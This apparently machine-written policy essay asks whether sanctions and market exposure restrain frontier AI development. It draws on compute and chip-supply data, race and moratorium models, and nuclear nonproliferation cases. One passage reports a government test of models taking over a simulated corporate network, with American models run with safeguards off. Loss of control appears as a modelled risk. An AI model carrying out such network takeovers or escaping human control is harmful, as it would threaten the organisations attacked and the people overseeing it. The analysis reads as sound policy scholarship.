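# Whether market and sanctions exposure restrains risky frontier AI development by firms and states

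## What would it mean for economic exposure to restrain AI development?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work to build the next ones. That work needs specialised chips, large outside investment and, eventually, paying customers, and no country supplies all of these alone. Governments and companies developing frontier AI therefore depend on outsiders who could cut off their chips, funding or sales. The question is whether the prospect of such a loss makes anyone more careful. Scholars have asked this about nuclear weapons for much longer than about AI.

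Economic exposure restrains AI development if a state or firm holds back from risky development because others could punish it economically for going ahead. Risky development means building or deploying frontier AI in ways that make large-scale harm, such as loss of control or serious misuse, more likely than a more cautious course would. Exposure is how much a state or firm would lose if others cut or restricted its trade, inputs, customers or capital, and it can be high even when nobody is threatening to do so. A cautious firm with much to lose is evidence of restraint by exposure only if the possible loss made it cautious.

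Trade is the broadest channel for a state. Another government can respond with a sanction, an economic penalty that a government imposes or threatens because of what a state or firm does. The penalty may apply to exports unrelated to AI. Suppliers abroad can also withhold inputs, above all chips and the machines that make them, and foreign investors can move their capital elsewhere. Lost customers and fines affect a state mostly through its companies.

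Economic pressure affects firms more directly than states. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on the industry. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a supplier could in principle stop their work. Capital is another weak point. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the frontier laboratories commercially fragile because their borrowing runs far ahead of their earnings and they depend on the market's continued confidence. The paper also notes that a growing volume of revenue comes from users outside the United States. Foreign customers could therefore withdraw their business, and foreign regulators could fine a firm or exclude it from their markets.

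An economic penalty may affect a state and its firms differently. Sanctions on a country's steel hurt steelmakers who had no say in its AI programme. A boycott of one AI laboratory may ruin it without swaying its government, especially if a domestic rival hires the staff and continues the work.

### Restraint, inability and delay

Restraint means choosing to delay or forgo something one is able to do. A laboratory shows restraint if it has a finished model that can break into corporate networks but keeps it off the market because its largest customers have said they would leave if the model were released. A laboratory that would release such a model tomorrow but cannot get the chips to train one is not showing restraint, because it is unable to build the model.

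A delay in AI development may or may not reflect restraint. A laboratory that postpones a training run by six months shows restraint if it wants the time for safety tests, but not if it is waiting for builders to finish a data centre. An outsider who sees only that no model came out cannot tell these cases apart, which makes it harder to test whether economic exposure restrains development.

The same distinction applies to what other countries can do. Denial means withholding what a programme needs, whatever its owner decides to do. If country A bans all sales of AI chips to country B, laboratories in B will get no chips even if they adopt every safety practice that A has ever recommended. Deterrence by penalty means threatening to harm the target if, and only if, it takes a stated step. For example, A could keep selling chips but announce that sales will stop on the day a laboratory in B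 trains a model above a certain size without letting inspectors in. Whether B keeps getting chips would then depend on its own conduct.

A penalty gives B no reason to be careful if B will suffer it either way. Suppose the careful course is worth 10 to B and the risky course 14. If only the risky course brings a loss of 6, its value falls to 8 and the careful course is better. If both courses bring that loss, the careful course is worth 4 and the risky course 8, so the risky course is still better by 4.

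Denial may still slow a programme, and a slower programme may be safer, but that is a different benefit from restraint. Once A has stopped selling chips, it can no longer threaten to stop. It can still offer to resume sales, and if B believes the offer, the ban becomes conditional on B's behaviour.

The legal form of a measure does not settle whether it works by denial or deterrence. An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of listed goods, services or technology to certain buyers, or requires a licence for it. The rule works as denial if it only names a country, but it can deter if the licence depends on how the buyer behaves. Conditional threats can also fail when the target doubts them or wants the gains from defying them badly enough.

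### Who can build frontier AI

Only a few firms, in the United States and China, can carry out the frontier AI development that a threat would have to prevent. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five American developers each used at the end of 2025. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models, and it is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. The median estimates were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under a million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. These estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere between about 1 million and 2.5 million.

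Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are behind their American rivals, though how far depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski report a July 2026 test by the British and American governments of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network that requires 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which were run with their safeguards switched off.

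The common claim that the United States and China hold 90 per cent of the compute that matters is based on old and limited data. The figure appears in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, updated in August 2026. A footnote there leads back to Epoch AI, which found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of large groups of linked AI chips) and China had 15 per cent. Those shares do add up to about 90 per cent, but the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of existing cluster performance. Epoch AI believed the overall distribution was broadly representative, but has since retired the dataset. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted data from the same institute, warned readers to treat the Chinese numbers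 as lower bounds.

A newer estimate puts the combined American and Chinese share of AI compute lower, at about 82 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, used customs records to put the American share since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent, including the chips that China makes itself. This is the better figure to use, although it counts where chips have ended up over several years, while the older one counted clusters at a single date. Compute is extremely concentrated on either estimate, and CNAS adds that companies in the two countries have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models.

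Location is also a poor guide to control. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many of these supercomputers are available remotely through cloud services, so the country that hosts a machine may not be the one that uses it. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI work.

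### Where the chips come from

The chips reach those data centres through a chain of specialised suppliers, and several links are chokepoints. A chokepoint is a part of a supply chain or financial network with so few suppliers that whoever governs them can cut others off. An undated overview by the research group MacroPolo lists the main suppliers of design software, lithography and memory. The data-centre row uses an Epoch AI estimate that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

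| Link | What it contributes | Main suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Lets engineers lay out circuits | Cadence, Synopsys | United States |
| Chip design | The plan of the AI chip itself | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon; Huawei | United States; China |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | Turns silicon wafers into chips | TSMC; Samsung | Taiwan; South Korea |
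| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the processor quickly | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Advanced packaging | Joins processor and memory in one unit | TSMC, ASE; Amkor; JCET | Taiwan; United States; China |
| Data centres | House and run the finished chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States |

The AI chip supply chain is most concentrated in its middle stages. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which cost more than $150 million each and take 18 months to build. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) controls about 90 per cent of advanced fabrication. In chip design, China has a national champion in Huawei, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

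A supplier is a chokepoint if a buyer who loses it could not find or build a substitute before the loss hurt. A large market share alone is not enough. Singapore holds 98 per cent of the market for integrated assembly tools, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, but it is rarely discussed as a power over AI. Substitution is currently hard for many components because demand is straining the whole supply chain, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes.

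Supply cutoffs also take effect at different speeds. Factories make the processor roughly 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships, and chips already in a data centre keep working after deliveries stop. A country that loses its chip supply therefore first loses the ability to add computing power, while a firm that rents its compute, or a customer who uses a model over the internet, can lose all access in a day.

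Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The United States also depends on foreign suppliers, since the most advanced lithography is Dutch and most of the advanced fabrication is Taiwanese. But it controls more of the supply chain than any other country, so fewer outsiders can disrupt its supply. It also has the most compute and the largest AI developers. This is a problem for the claim that exposure restrains AI development, because the restraint should then be strongest where there is the least frontier development.

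### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that economic ties can let one side coerce the other, even when their dependence looks mutual. Many liberal theorists of international relations had expected such coercion to rarely be worthwhile, because a country that cut off its partner would hurt its own exporters and banks. But global finance, data and supply chains tend to grow around a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored its sanctions, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have had no presence in America. Those penalties had force largely because of America's place in the global financial network.

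On this account, a government needs both the right position in the network and domestic institutions that let it give orders to the hub. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could both monitor financial messaging and cut others off from it, so long as its allies agreed. It could also monitor the internet, but it had no institutions for demanding that other states lose access. The chip supply chain looks more like the financial case, with hubs in several allied countries whose governments would have to act together.

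The theory explains who can hurt whom, but it does not imply that exposure leads to restraint. Farrell and Newman list both choking off economic flows and deterring unwanted actions among the uses of a hub, so the same chokepoint can be used to deny access or to make a conditional threat. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the "bargaining advantage" it brings, and a bargain requires that the other side can gain something by giving way.

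Using economic leverage also weakens it. Woodward and Rogoyski, who apply the theory to frontier AI, write that "coercion invites exit", and their best example is satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China pay for their own systems, which left each of them less exposed.

### The rival explanation

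Political culture could explain who holds back from risky AI development, and economic exposure may have little to do with it. Political culture here means the lasting beliefs, identities and habits of a society or its leaders about power, risk and technology. On this view, a government that sees AI as a matter of national greatness will accept heavy losses to lead, and a laboratory whose founders fear the technology will be careful even without outside threats.

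Economic exposure and culture are competing explanations for a developer's caution, and they predict different behavior. If exposure explains the caution, a developer should slow down after a credible penalty appears and speed up again once it is gone, and its internal documents should focus on the potential loss. Developers with similar beliefs but very different exposure should also behave differently. If culture explains it, caution should begin before any threat and outlast it, and equally exposed developers should behave differently when their beliefs differ. Public statements are weak evidence for either explanation, because a firm afraid of losing customers has an incentive to describe its caution as a matter of principle.

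## When does the prospect of economic loss outweigh the gain from building?

A government or firm that weighs only costs and benefits will hold back from risky AI development if the penalty it expects is larger than the extra gain it expects. In symbols, it holds back if

p × L > G

where p is the probability that others penalise it, L is what it would lose if they did, and G is the expected extra gain: how much better off the risky course would leave it than the careful one if nobody imposed a penalty.

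A hypothetical country with a $2 trillion economy is considering a risky AI programme. Its leaders see a 50 per cent chance that other countries will respond with sanctions that cost 3 per cent of GDP a year for five years. The sanctions would cost $60 billion a year, or $300 billion in all, so the expected loss is $150 billion. If the programme is worth $100 billion, the country gives it up. But if the leaders see a 10 per cent chance of a benefit worth a year's GDP, the programme's expected value is $200 billion, and they go ahead despite the same threat.

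The example leaves out economic growth and interest. It also assumes that leaders treat a sure loss of $150 billion and an even chance of losing $300 billion as equally bad, which real leaders may not do. The example is still useful for finding where a threat can fail.

### What goes into the expected loss

The probability of a penalty is the chance that outsiders notice the risky step, multiplied by the chance that they then punish it. The 50 per cent in the example could mean that outsiders are certain to notice the step and have a 50 per cent chance of punishing it. If they had only a 60 per cent chance of noticing it, the probability of a penalty would fall to 30 per cent and the expected loss to $90 billion, so even the $100 billion programme would go ahead.

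Detection may be easy for some AI programmes and very hard for others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect a national project to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, to look quite different from civilian AI and have few ties to the rest of the economy. These differences would help inspectors verify that a state was not running such a project. This is plausible for a secret government project, but less convincing for today's leading developers, which are commercial firms using rented hardware. Developers can also create risk by omitting something, such as a round of safety tests, and a satellite photograph of a data centre won't show the omission.

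The threat must also be credible. Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, so a target may reasonably doubt that the country will follow through. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, found that informal coalitions did worse than a single country acting alone, even though a large coalition leaves the target with fewer other places to trade. Their members agreed to sanctions and then gradually resumed trading, which gave the target a reason to wait. Coalitions held together better when an international organisation supported them.

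*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the best-known source of evidence on the size of the loss, covers 174 episodes from the First World War to 2000. Successful sanctions cost the target 3.3 per cent of its national product on average, compared with 1.6 per cent for failures. These averages exclude the United Nations sanctions on Iraq, which were far more severe than the rest. The threatened loss in the invented example is therefore about as large as the loss from a typical successful sanction. But the book finds at most a weak correlation between economic hardship and a government's willingness to change course. A firm's possible loss is also limited, because it has nothing more to lose once it is bankrupt.

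The effect of a threatened loss also depends on who bears it. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) argues that ruling elites can often protect themselves and their supporters by shifting the burden onto opponents or people without political rights. If the invented country's leaders care about only a third of the $300 billion, they will act as though the expected loss were $50 billion. This may be why sanctions succeed less often against autocracies. Hufbauer and colleagues count 28 per cent of cases against autocracies as successes, compared with 47 per cent of those against democracies, although the evidence for a difference is only modest once they control for other factors.

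Finally, the target needs some assurance that restraint will spare it. If it might suffer sanctions anyway, the condition becomes

(p − q) × L > G

where q is the probability of a penalty after the careful course. Suppose the leaders see a 20 per cent chance that their rivals will find some other pretext for sanctions. Their own conduct then changes the probability by only 30 percentage points, which is worth $90 billion, and they build.

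Assurance is hardest to give between adversaries. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, found that states concede less when they expect frequent conflict with the country threatening them. A concession now may weaken them in the next dispute. Hufbauer and colleagues similarly report that sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases where relations had been cordial and in 19 per cent where they had been antagonistic.

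### The fear that a rival will succeed

So far the gain, G, has included only what the country would win for itself. Its leaders may also want to stop a rival from winning. If building lowers the chance of a rival's success by r, and that success would mean a loss of D for the country, the total gain from building is G + r × D.

Suppose the leaders of the country that gave up the $100 billion programme also believe that a rival's success would cost the country $1 trillion, or half a year's GDP, and that building would make this 10 percentage points less likely. Reducing that risk is worth $100 billion to them, which raises the programme's total value to $200 billion. The threat of losing $150 billion would then no longer stop them from building.

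American leaders do describe the stakes of AI in these terms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Analysts disagree about whether the prize is that large. Some cited in the paper think spies would soon copy any breakthrough, and the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. But a leader who expects the winner to dominate the world, rightly or wrongly, will put D so high that no ordinary sanction can match it.

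Fear of a rival can also make a penalty more effective if the penalty applies to both countries. If the same threat restrains the rival, r falls and each country has less reason to build. A threat against only one country does not change r.

### Three accounts of how trade restrains states

Most research on whether economic exposure makes states cautious is about war. Three explanations of how trade might prevent war have dominated this research, and each has different implications for AI.

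The opportunity-cost account applies the inequality to war. Fighting interrupts trade, so states that trade heavily have more to lose. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) includes among the standard criticisms the objection that caution on one side may embolden the other. If everyone knows that a state has too much to lose from a war, its enemy can push harder, so the overall effect on the risk of war is unclear. Likewise, if an AI developer with a lot to lose slows down, a less exposed rival could notice and speed up.

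Gartzke, Li and Boehmer set out the costly-signalling account in *Investing in the Peace*. They argue that wars often begin because each side misjudges how much the other is willing to bear. Words alone are unconvincing, but a government that lets investors flee or trade collapse during a dispute shows that it is serious, and the two sides can then settle without fighting. They conclude that fear of losing these ties may prevent minor clashes but usually not serious ones, and their statistics link peace with shared capital markets. In this account, exposure helps by giving states something to sacrifice in public. A government that wanted to stop a foreign AI programme could prove its resolve by first accepting losses to its own exporters. Theorists still disagree about the mathematics, because in other versions of the same kind of game the cost of lost trade does make war less likely.

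Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) focuses on states' expectations of future trade. A state that depends on trade has a good reason to keep the peace if it expects that trade to continue. If it expects others to cut it off, its dependence becomes a reason to fight while it still can. For AI, this would mean that a country restrains itself to protect its chip supply only while it expects to keep that supply.

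The outbreak of war in 1914 is the usual test of whether the prospect of economic loss restrains states. Britain was Germany's largest export market, and they fought anyway, which counts against a simple opportunity-cost account. Signalling did not prevent the war either, since the crisis went from an assassination to a general war in under six weeks and no government used economic sacrifice to show how far it would go. Copeland's account fits the case better because he finds that German leaders feared losing access to markets and raw materials. Other historians put far more weight on German leaders' fear of Russia's growing army.

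Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is harder for all three theories to explain. The European Union accounted for more than a third of Russia's trade in goods, and Western governments had threatened severe sanctions for months. An opportunity-cost theorist can reply that Moscow expected mild sanctions, as it had received after seizing Crimea in 2014, or that it valued control of Ukraine above any likely loss. Both replies are plausible, but if the gain can always be set high enough to fit the outcome, the inequality cannot predict anything. A signalling theorist can point out that Europe needed Russian gas and had not accepted any loss in advance to show that it would act. Copeland's account fits poorly because trade prospects were not especially bleak. A new gas pipeline to Germany was complete and awaiting approval.

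These two wars show that heavy trade does not guarantee restraint. They are not evidence of how often trade does restrain states, because they leave out any cases where it prevented a war.

### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in about a third of cases. Sanctions achieved modest aims, such as freeing a political prisoner, 51 per cent of the time, but only 31 per cent of attempts (19 of 62) to weaken an important military power or force some other major policy change succeeded. Giving up a leading AI programme would surely count as a major change.

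Pape thinks even the overall figure is much too high. He went back to an earlier edition of the data, in which the authors had counted 40 successes among 115 cases, and accepted only five:

| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target gave way | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Impossible to tell | 3 |
| Real success | 5 |

Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the book, disputed the recount in the same journal, and *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* appeared there in reply. Much of the gap arises because Pape measures what sanctions achieve by themselves, whereas Elliott and her colleagues give them credit for contributing to a result. The looser standard seems fair for AI, since nobody expects economic pressure to be the only influence on a government. But it makes the success rate a poor guide to how much the sanctions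 contributed.

Pape expects sanctions to fail because nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they see as the national interest, and because modern states can find substitutes for much of what they lose. Both reasons apply to an AI programme that the public regards as a source of national pride.

The larger problem is that these datasets mostly record sanctions that governments imposed. This produces a selection effect, because those most afraid of sanctions never provoke them, so sanctions fall mainly on those who do not mind them. Suppose 100 states would like to start a forbidden programme. Sixty fear sanctions and never begin. The other 40 go ahead and suffer sanctions, and four of them then stop. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 10 per cent, although the prospect or experience of sanctions stopped 64 of the 100.

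*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) captures some of the missing cases, in which the target gives way before any sanction begins. These cases are on record because American law on trade, labour standards and environmental protection requires officials to announce threats formally. Across 195 disputes, the United States did not impose the threatened sanctions in 69 per cent of cases. It won significant concessions in two-thirds of those disputes, compared with 41.7 per cent of the disputes in which it imposed sanctions.

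| Subject of the dispute | Success when the threat was enough | Success after imposition |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 56% of 71 cases | 33% of 15 cases |
| Labour standards | 58% of 26 cases | 0% of 7 cases |
| Environmental rules | 92% of 38 cases | 53% of 38 cases |

The pattern is the same in all three areas, although for trade barriers it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is harder to apply to AI, because these disputes were over matters like import rules and fishing nets. Pape had already objected that trade disputes reveal little about more ambitious political demands. Drezner answers that higher stakes would lower success rates for threats and imposed sanctions alike, so threats would keep their advantage. That is a fair defence of his comparison, but it gives no reason to expect two-thirds of threats to succeed against a government that thinks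 its security is at stake.

He also notes that the hidden cases include both targets that comply before anyone has made a threat and senders that never make a threat because they expect it to fail. Not every state that holds back is therefore a hidden success for sanctions. In real life, some of the 60 cautious states in the example might never have wanted the programme. Research on nuclear weapons has faced the same problem.

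Threats also lead targets to reduce their exposure, as happened with the rivals to GPS. Nicholas Mulder's *The Economic Weapon* (2022), a history of sanctions between the world wars, argues that the threat of blockade pushed Germany, Italy and Japan towards self-sufficiency. They remembered what the Allied blockade had done to Germany in the First World War. When the League of Nations sanctioned Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935, Italy still completed its conquest, and the episode gave other governments another reason to stockpile materials, develop substitutes and seize territory with the resources they lacked. Small states had responded differently to threats. League threats against Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925 are among the few cases in the early Hufbauer data that ended before anyone imposed sanctions.

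The inequality shows why a state threatened with sanctions would prepare for them. Suppose the invented country spends $20 billion on stockpiles and domestic factories, and this cuts its loss under sanctions from 3 per cent of GDP a year to 1 per cent. Its expected loss falls from $150 billion to $50 billion. The programme's $100 billion gain now leaves the country $30 billion ahead after paying for the preparations.

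### A model of a superintelligence moratorium

The inequality has so far left out the developer's own fear of a catastrophe, which could favour restraint without any outside threat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this fear in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to work out when two rival states would each have an interest in accepting a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Its assumptions are explicit, however, so readers can check what follows from them.

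Each state either races or pauses. Pausing here is closer to slow and perfectly safe development, because a state that pauses can still win. Racing improves a state's chances of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent probability that it loses control of the system, which harms both states. That figure is an assumption informed by surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

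The choice depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap is how far the front-runner leads the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, a small lead counts for less.
- The cost of losing control, C, is measured against a safe win, which has a value of 1. If C is 2, losing control is twice as bad as winning is good.

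Consider two equal states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely, so pausing is worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time, and its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Pausing becomes better than racing once C passes about 1.6.

If the rival is already racing, C must be far higher before pausing makes sense. A state that pauses has only an 18 per cent chance of winning and still faces a catastrophe risk of about 12 per cent from the rival's system. Racing raises its chance of winning to 50 per cent but raises the total risk only to 15 per cent. Because pausing alone reduces the risk so little, it is the better choice only when C exceeds about 8.9.

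In general, let P be a state's chance of winning when both sides behave alike, s the chance that a racing winner keeps control, and B = (1 − s)/σ the boost from racing. A state facing a rival that pauses should also pause if

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1

and a state facing a rival that races should pause if

C ≥ sW(1 − P)(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

These thresholds define four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, C is so low that both states race, while in Safe Harmony it is so high that both pause. In Trust, which lies between them, each state pauses if it expects the other to and races otherwise. Katzke and Futerman believe the real contest is a case of Trust. The fourth world, Subversion, arises when one state leads. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

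Roussel and colleagues leave sanctions out of their model, but they are easy to add. If outsiders punish racing and spare states that pause, the payoff from racing falls by the expected penalty, F. With equal states, the threshold for pausing alongside a pausing rival then falls by about 8.2 × F, and the threshold for pausing while the rival races falls by about 36.5 × F. The second threshold falls faster because a state's choice changes the risk of catastrophe very little when its rival races, so a modest penalty can substitute for a great deal of fear of catastrophe.

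If winning is worth a year's GDP to the invented country, an expected penalty of $150 billion makes F equal to 0.075. The last row of the table applies that penalty to the case in the first row. All the values come from the paper's formulas for two equal states.

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses, once C exceeds | Pause even if the rival races, once C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
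| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, with a penalty of 0.075 | 1.0 | 6.1 |

The penalty discourages racing, but doubling states' uncertainty about what will produce superintelligence discourages it more. With the greater uncertainty, racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning to only 68 per cent, rather than 82 per cent. A belief that superintelligence is close and easy to reach could therefore undo the effect of a fairly serious sanctions threat.

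The penalty would have to be much larger if neither state feared catastrophe. With C at zero, F must reach about 0.24 before each state will pause regardless of what the other does. For the invented country, this is an expected loss of about $485 billion. If it still saw only a 50 per cent chance of sanctions, they would have to cost nearly 10 per cent of GDP a year for five years, about three times the average in the successful cases that Hufbauer and colleagues studied. On these assumptions, economic pressure of a normal size can persuade a government to pause only if it already worries about losing control.

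A lot depends on how worried governments are. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control, C, is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the international AI safety summits and the creation of government safety institutes. These show growing concern among researchers and the public, and some official attention. They are much weaker evidence of how high C is for the few leaders who would make the decision, some of whom talk mainly about winning.

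The model also simplifies in ways that matter for sanctions. Its two states each choose only once, whereas real sanctions take time and their targets adapt. It treats each state as a single decision-maker, so it cannot represent leaders who pass the cost on to others. Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would make pausing harder to sustain.

When one state is ahead in the race, a penalty may need to target only the laggard. Suppose W is still 1 and σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states behaved alike. The leader will then pause whatever the laggard does once C exceeds about 1.4. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and it will keep racing until C passes 3.6. An expected penalty on the laggard worth an eighth of a safe win would close that gap and bring both states to a pause.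 The leader needs no penalty because it already prefers to pause. The United States currently leads in compute, but its president has shown no preference for pausing.

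## Did trade dependence and sanctions stop states from building nuclear weapons?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, although many more have the industry and scientists to build them. Trade may be part of the reason, because a state whose bomb programme is discovered can lose aid, loans, export markets and foreign investment. Two political scientists use that risk to explain why states hold back. Etel Solingen focuses on who governs a country and how they stay in power, while Nicholas Miller focuses on whether the United States had made a credible threat of sanctions.

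### Why some governments have more to lose

Solingen (1994) argues in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* that governments opening their economies are more likely to accept limits on nuclear weapons than inward-looking, nationalist or radical religious ones. She attributes this difference to the ruling coalition, the groups whose support keeps a government in power, such as exporters, bankers, the army or protected state industries.

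Some leaders stay in power by delivering growth through foreign trade, which requires export markets, foreign capital and imported technology. A bomb programme puts all of these at risk, because other governments may respond with sanctions and investors may leave a region that looks dangerous. Slower growth would then weaken the leaders' support at home, so they have a reason to avoid the bomb even if their generals want it.

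Inward-looking leaders rely on self-sufficiency, state-run industry and nationalism. They have less trade to lose, and a bomb may help them against domestic rivals as a symbol of national strength.

Suppose sanctions would cost a country's exporters $10 billion a year but bring its protected manufacturers $2 billion in sales from foreign competitors. The threat of sanctions would give a government that depends on the exporters' support a strong reason to stop its nuclear weapons program, but it would give no reason to a government that depends on the manufacturers. A country can therefore become easier or harder to deter when a different coalition takes over.

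Sanctions can therefore also weaken the people most likely to oppose building a bomb. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of her 2007 book *Nuclear Logics*, Solingen warns that broad economic sanctions sometimes help uncompromising leaders unite the nation behind them. If sanctions ruin exporters, the coalition that wanted good relations abroad loses its strongest members.

### South Korea, Taiwan and North Korea

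South Korea and Taiwan faced hostile neighbours, and both worked towards a bomb before giving way to American pressure. Solingen argues that they gave way because their leaders had staked their rule on economic growth. South Korea's President Park Chung-hee needed foreign markets, capital and technology to keep the economy growing and the country stable. Taiwan's ruling Kuomintang relied on exports and foreign investment, and used export earnings to build reserves against diplomatic isolation.

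American pressure alone doesn't explain why Taiwan stopped its nuclear weapons program, because the United States also pressed other countries that refused to stop. Solingen quotes the analyst Joseph Yager, who asked why Taiwan's government had yielded "so readily to U.S. demands". She thinks it yielded because defiance would have wrecked its economic strategy.

North Korea's leaders pursued nuclear weapons from early on, even though China and the Soviet Union protected the country and China had fought a war on its side. Since the 1950s they had based their rule on *juche*, a doctrine of self-reliance, which left outsiders with little trade they could threaten to cut off. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

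The comparison supports Solingen's explanation of why the two exporters gave in more than it explains why they started. South Korea was already growing through exports when Park launched his programme in the early 1970s. Taiwan promised to stop in the 1970s but later resumed sensitive work. That work ended only in 1988, after a senior scientist passed the programme's secrets to the CIA and the United States made Taiwan shut down a key reactor. Trade exposure did not keep either government from trying to build nuclear weapons, but it made both yield once the United States found out and insisted.

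Yager described Taiwan's work as preparation for a nuclear option, short of actual weapons. This is another limit on what trade and sanctions exposure achieved, since a state with a lot to lose may hold off on building weapons but stay close enough to build them quickly.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil are a useful comparison because no superpower promised to protect them if they stopped developing nuclear weapons capabilities. According to Solingen, both worked on these capabilities for more than two decades before stopping. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

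They also had little to fear from abroad. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016), which explains the spread of nuclear weapons by states' security needs, opens with a remark by a Brazilian navy minister of the early 1980s: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." A lack of threats is a good reason not to build a bomb, but it cannot explain why Brazil changed its policy, because it applied just as well during the two decades in which Brazil kept the possibility open.

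The change fits Solingen's account. Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor in Brazil were opening their economies to foreign trade and investment when they completed the nuclear agreement. But the military had given up power in both countries by 1985, and civilian presidents had begun nuclear cooperation before either man took office. Solingen thinks economic liberalisation is a better guide to nuclear restraint than democracy, but the two came so close together in Argentina and Brazil that it is hard to tell which mattered more.

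### Miller's test of American sanctions

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) asks whether fear of American sanctions stopped states from starting nuclear programmes in the first place. He analyses a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He measures how much each country depended on the United States, economically and for its security, by its trade with the United States, the economic and military aid it received, and the American troops stationed there.

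Dependence on the United States should restrain states only if they believe it will impose sanctions. Before the mid-1970s they had little reason to believe this, because Washington rarely threatened sanctions over nuclear programmes and had even considered helping France with its weapons. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress passed a series of laws, beginning in 1976, that made American support conditional on a state's nuclear conduct, so a president who wanted to spare a friendly government had to find a way around the law.

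Miller therefore expects dependent states to become less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the late 1970s, and his results show that pattern. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concludes that the deterrent effect of sanctions largely explains the worldwide decline in nuclear programmes. According to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of his research, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only two, Iran and Iraq, did so afterwards.

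| Period | States closely tied to the United States | States with few such ties |
|---|---|---|
| Before the laws of the late 1970s | Some start programmes, including South Korea and Taiwan | Some start programmes, including Libya |
| After those laws | No firmly aligned state starts one | Iran and Iraq start programmes |

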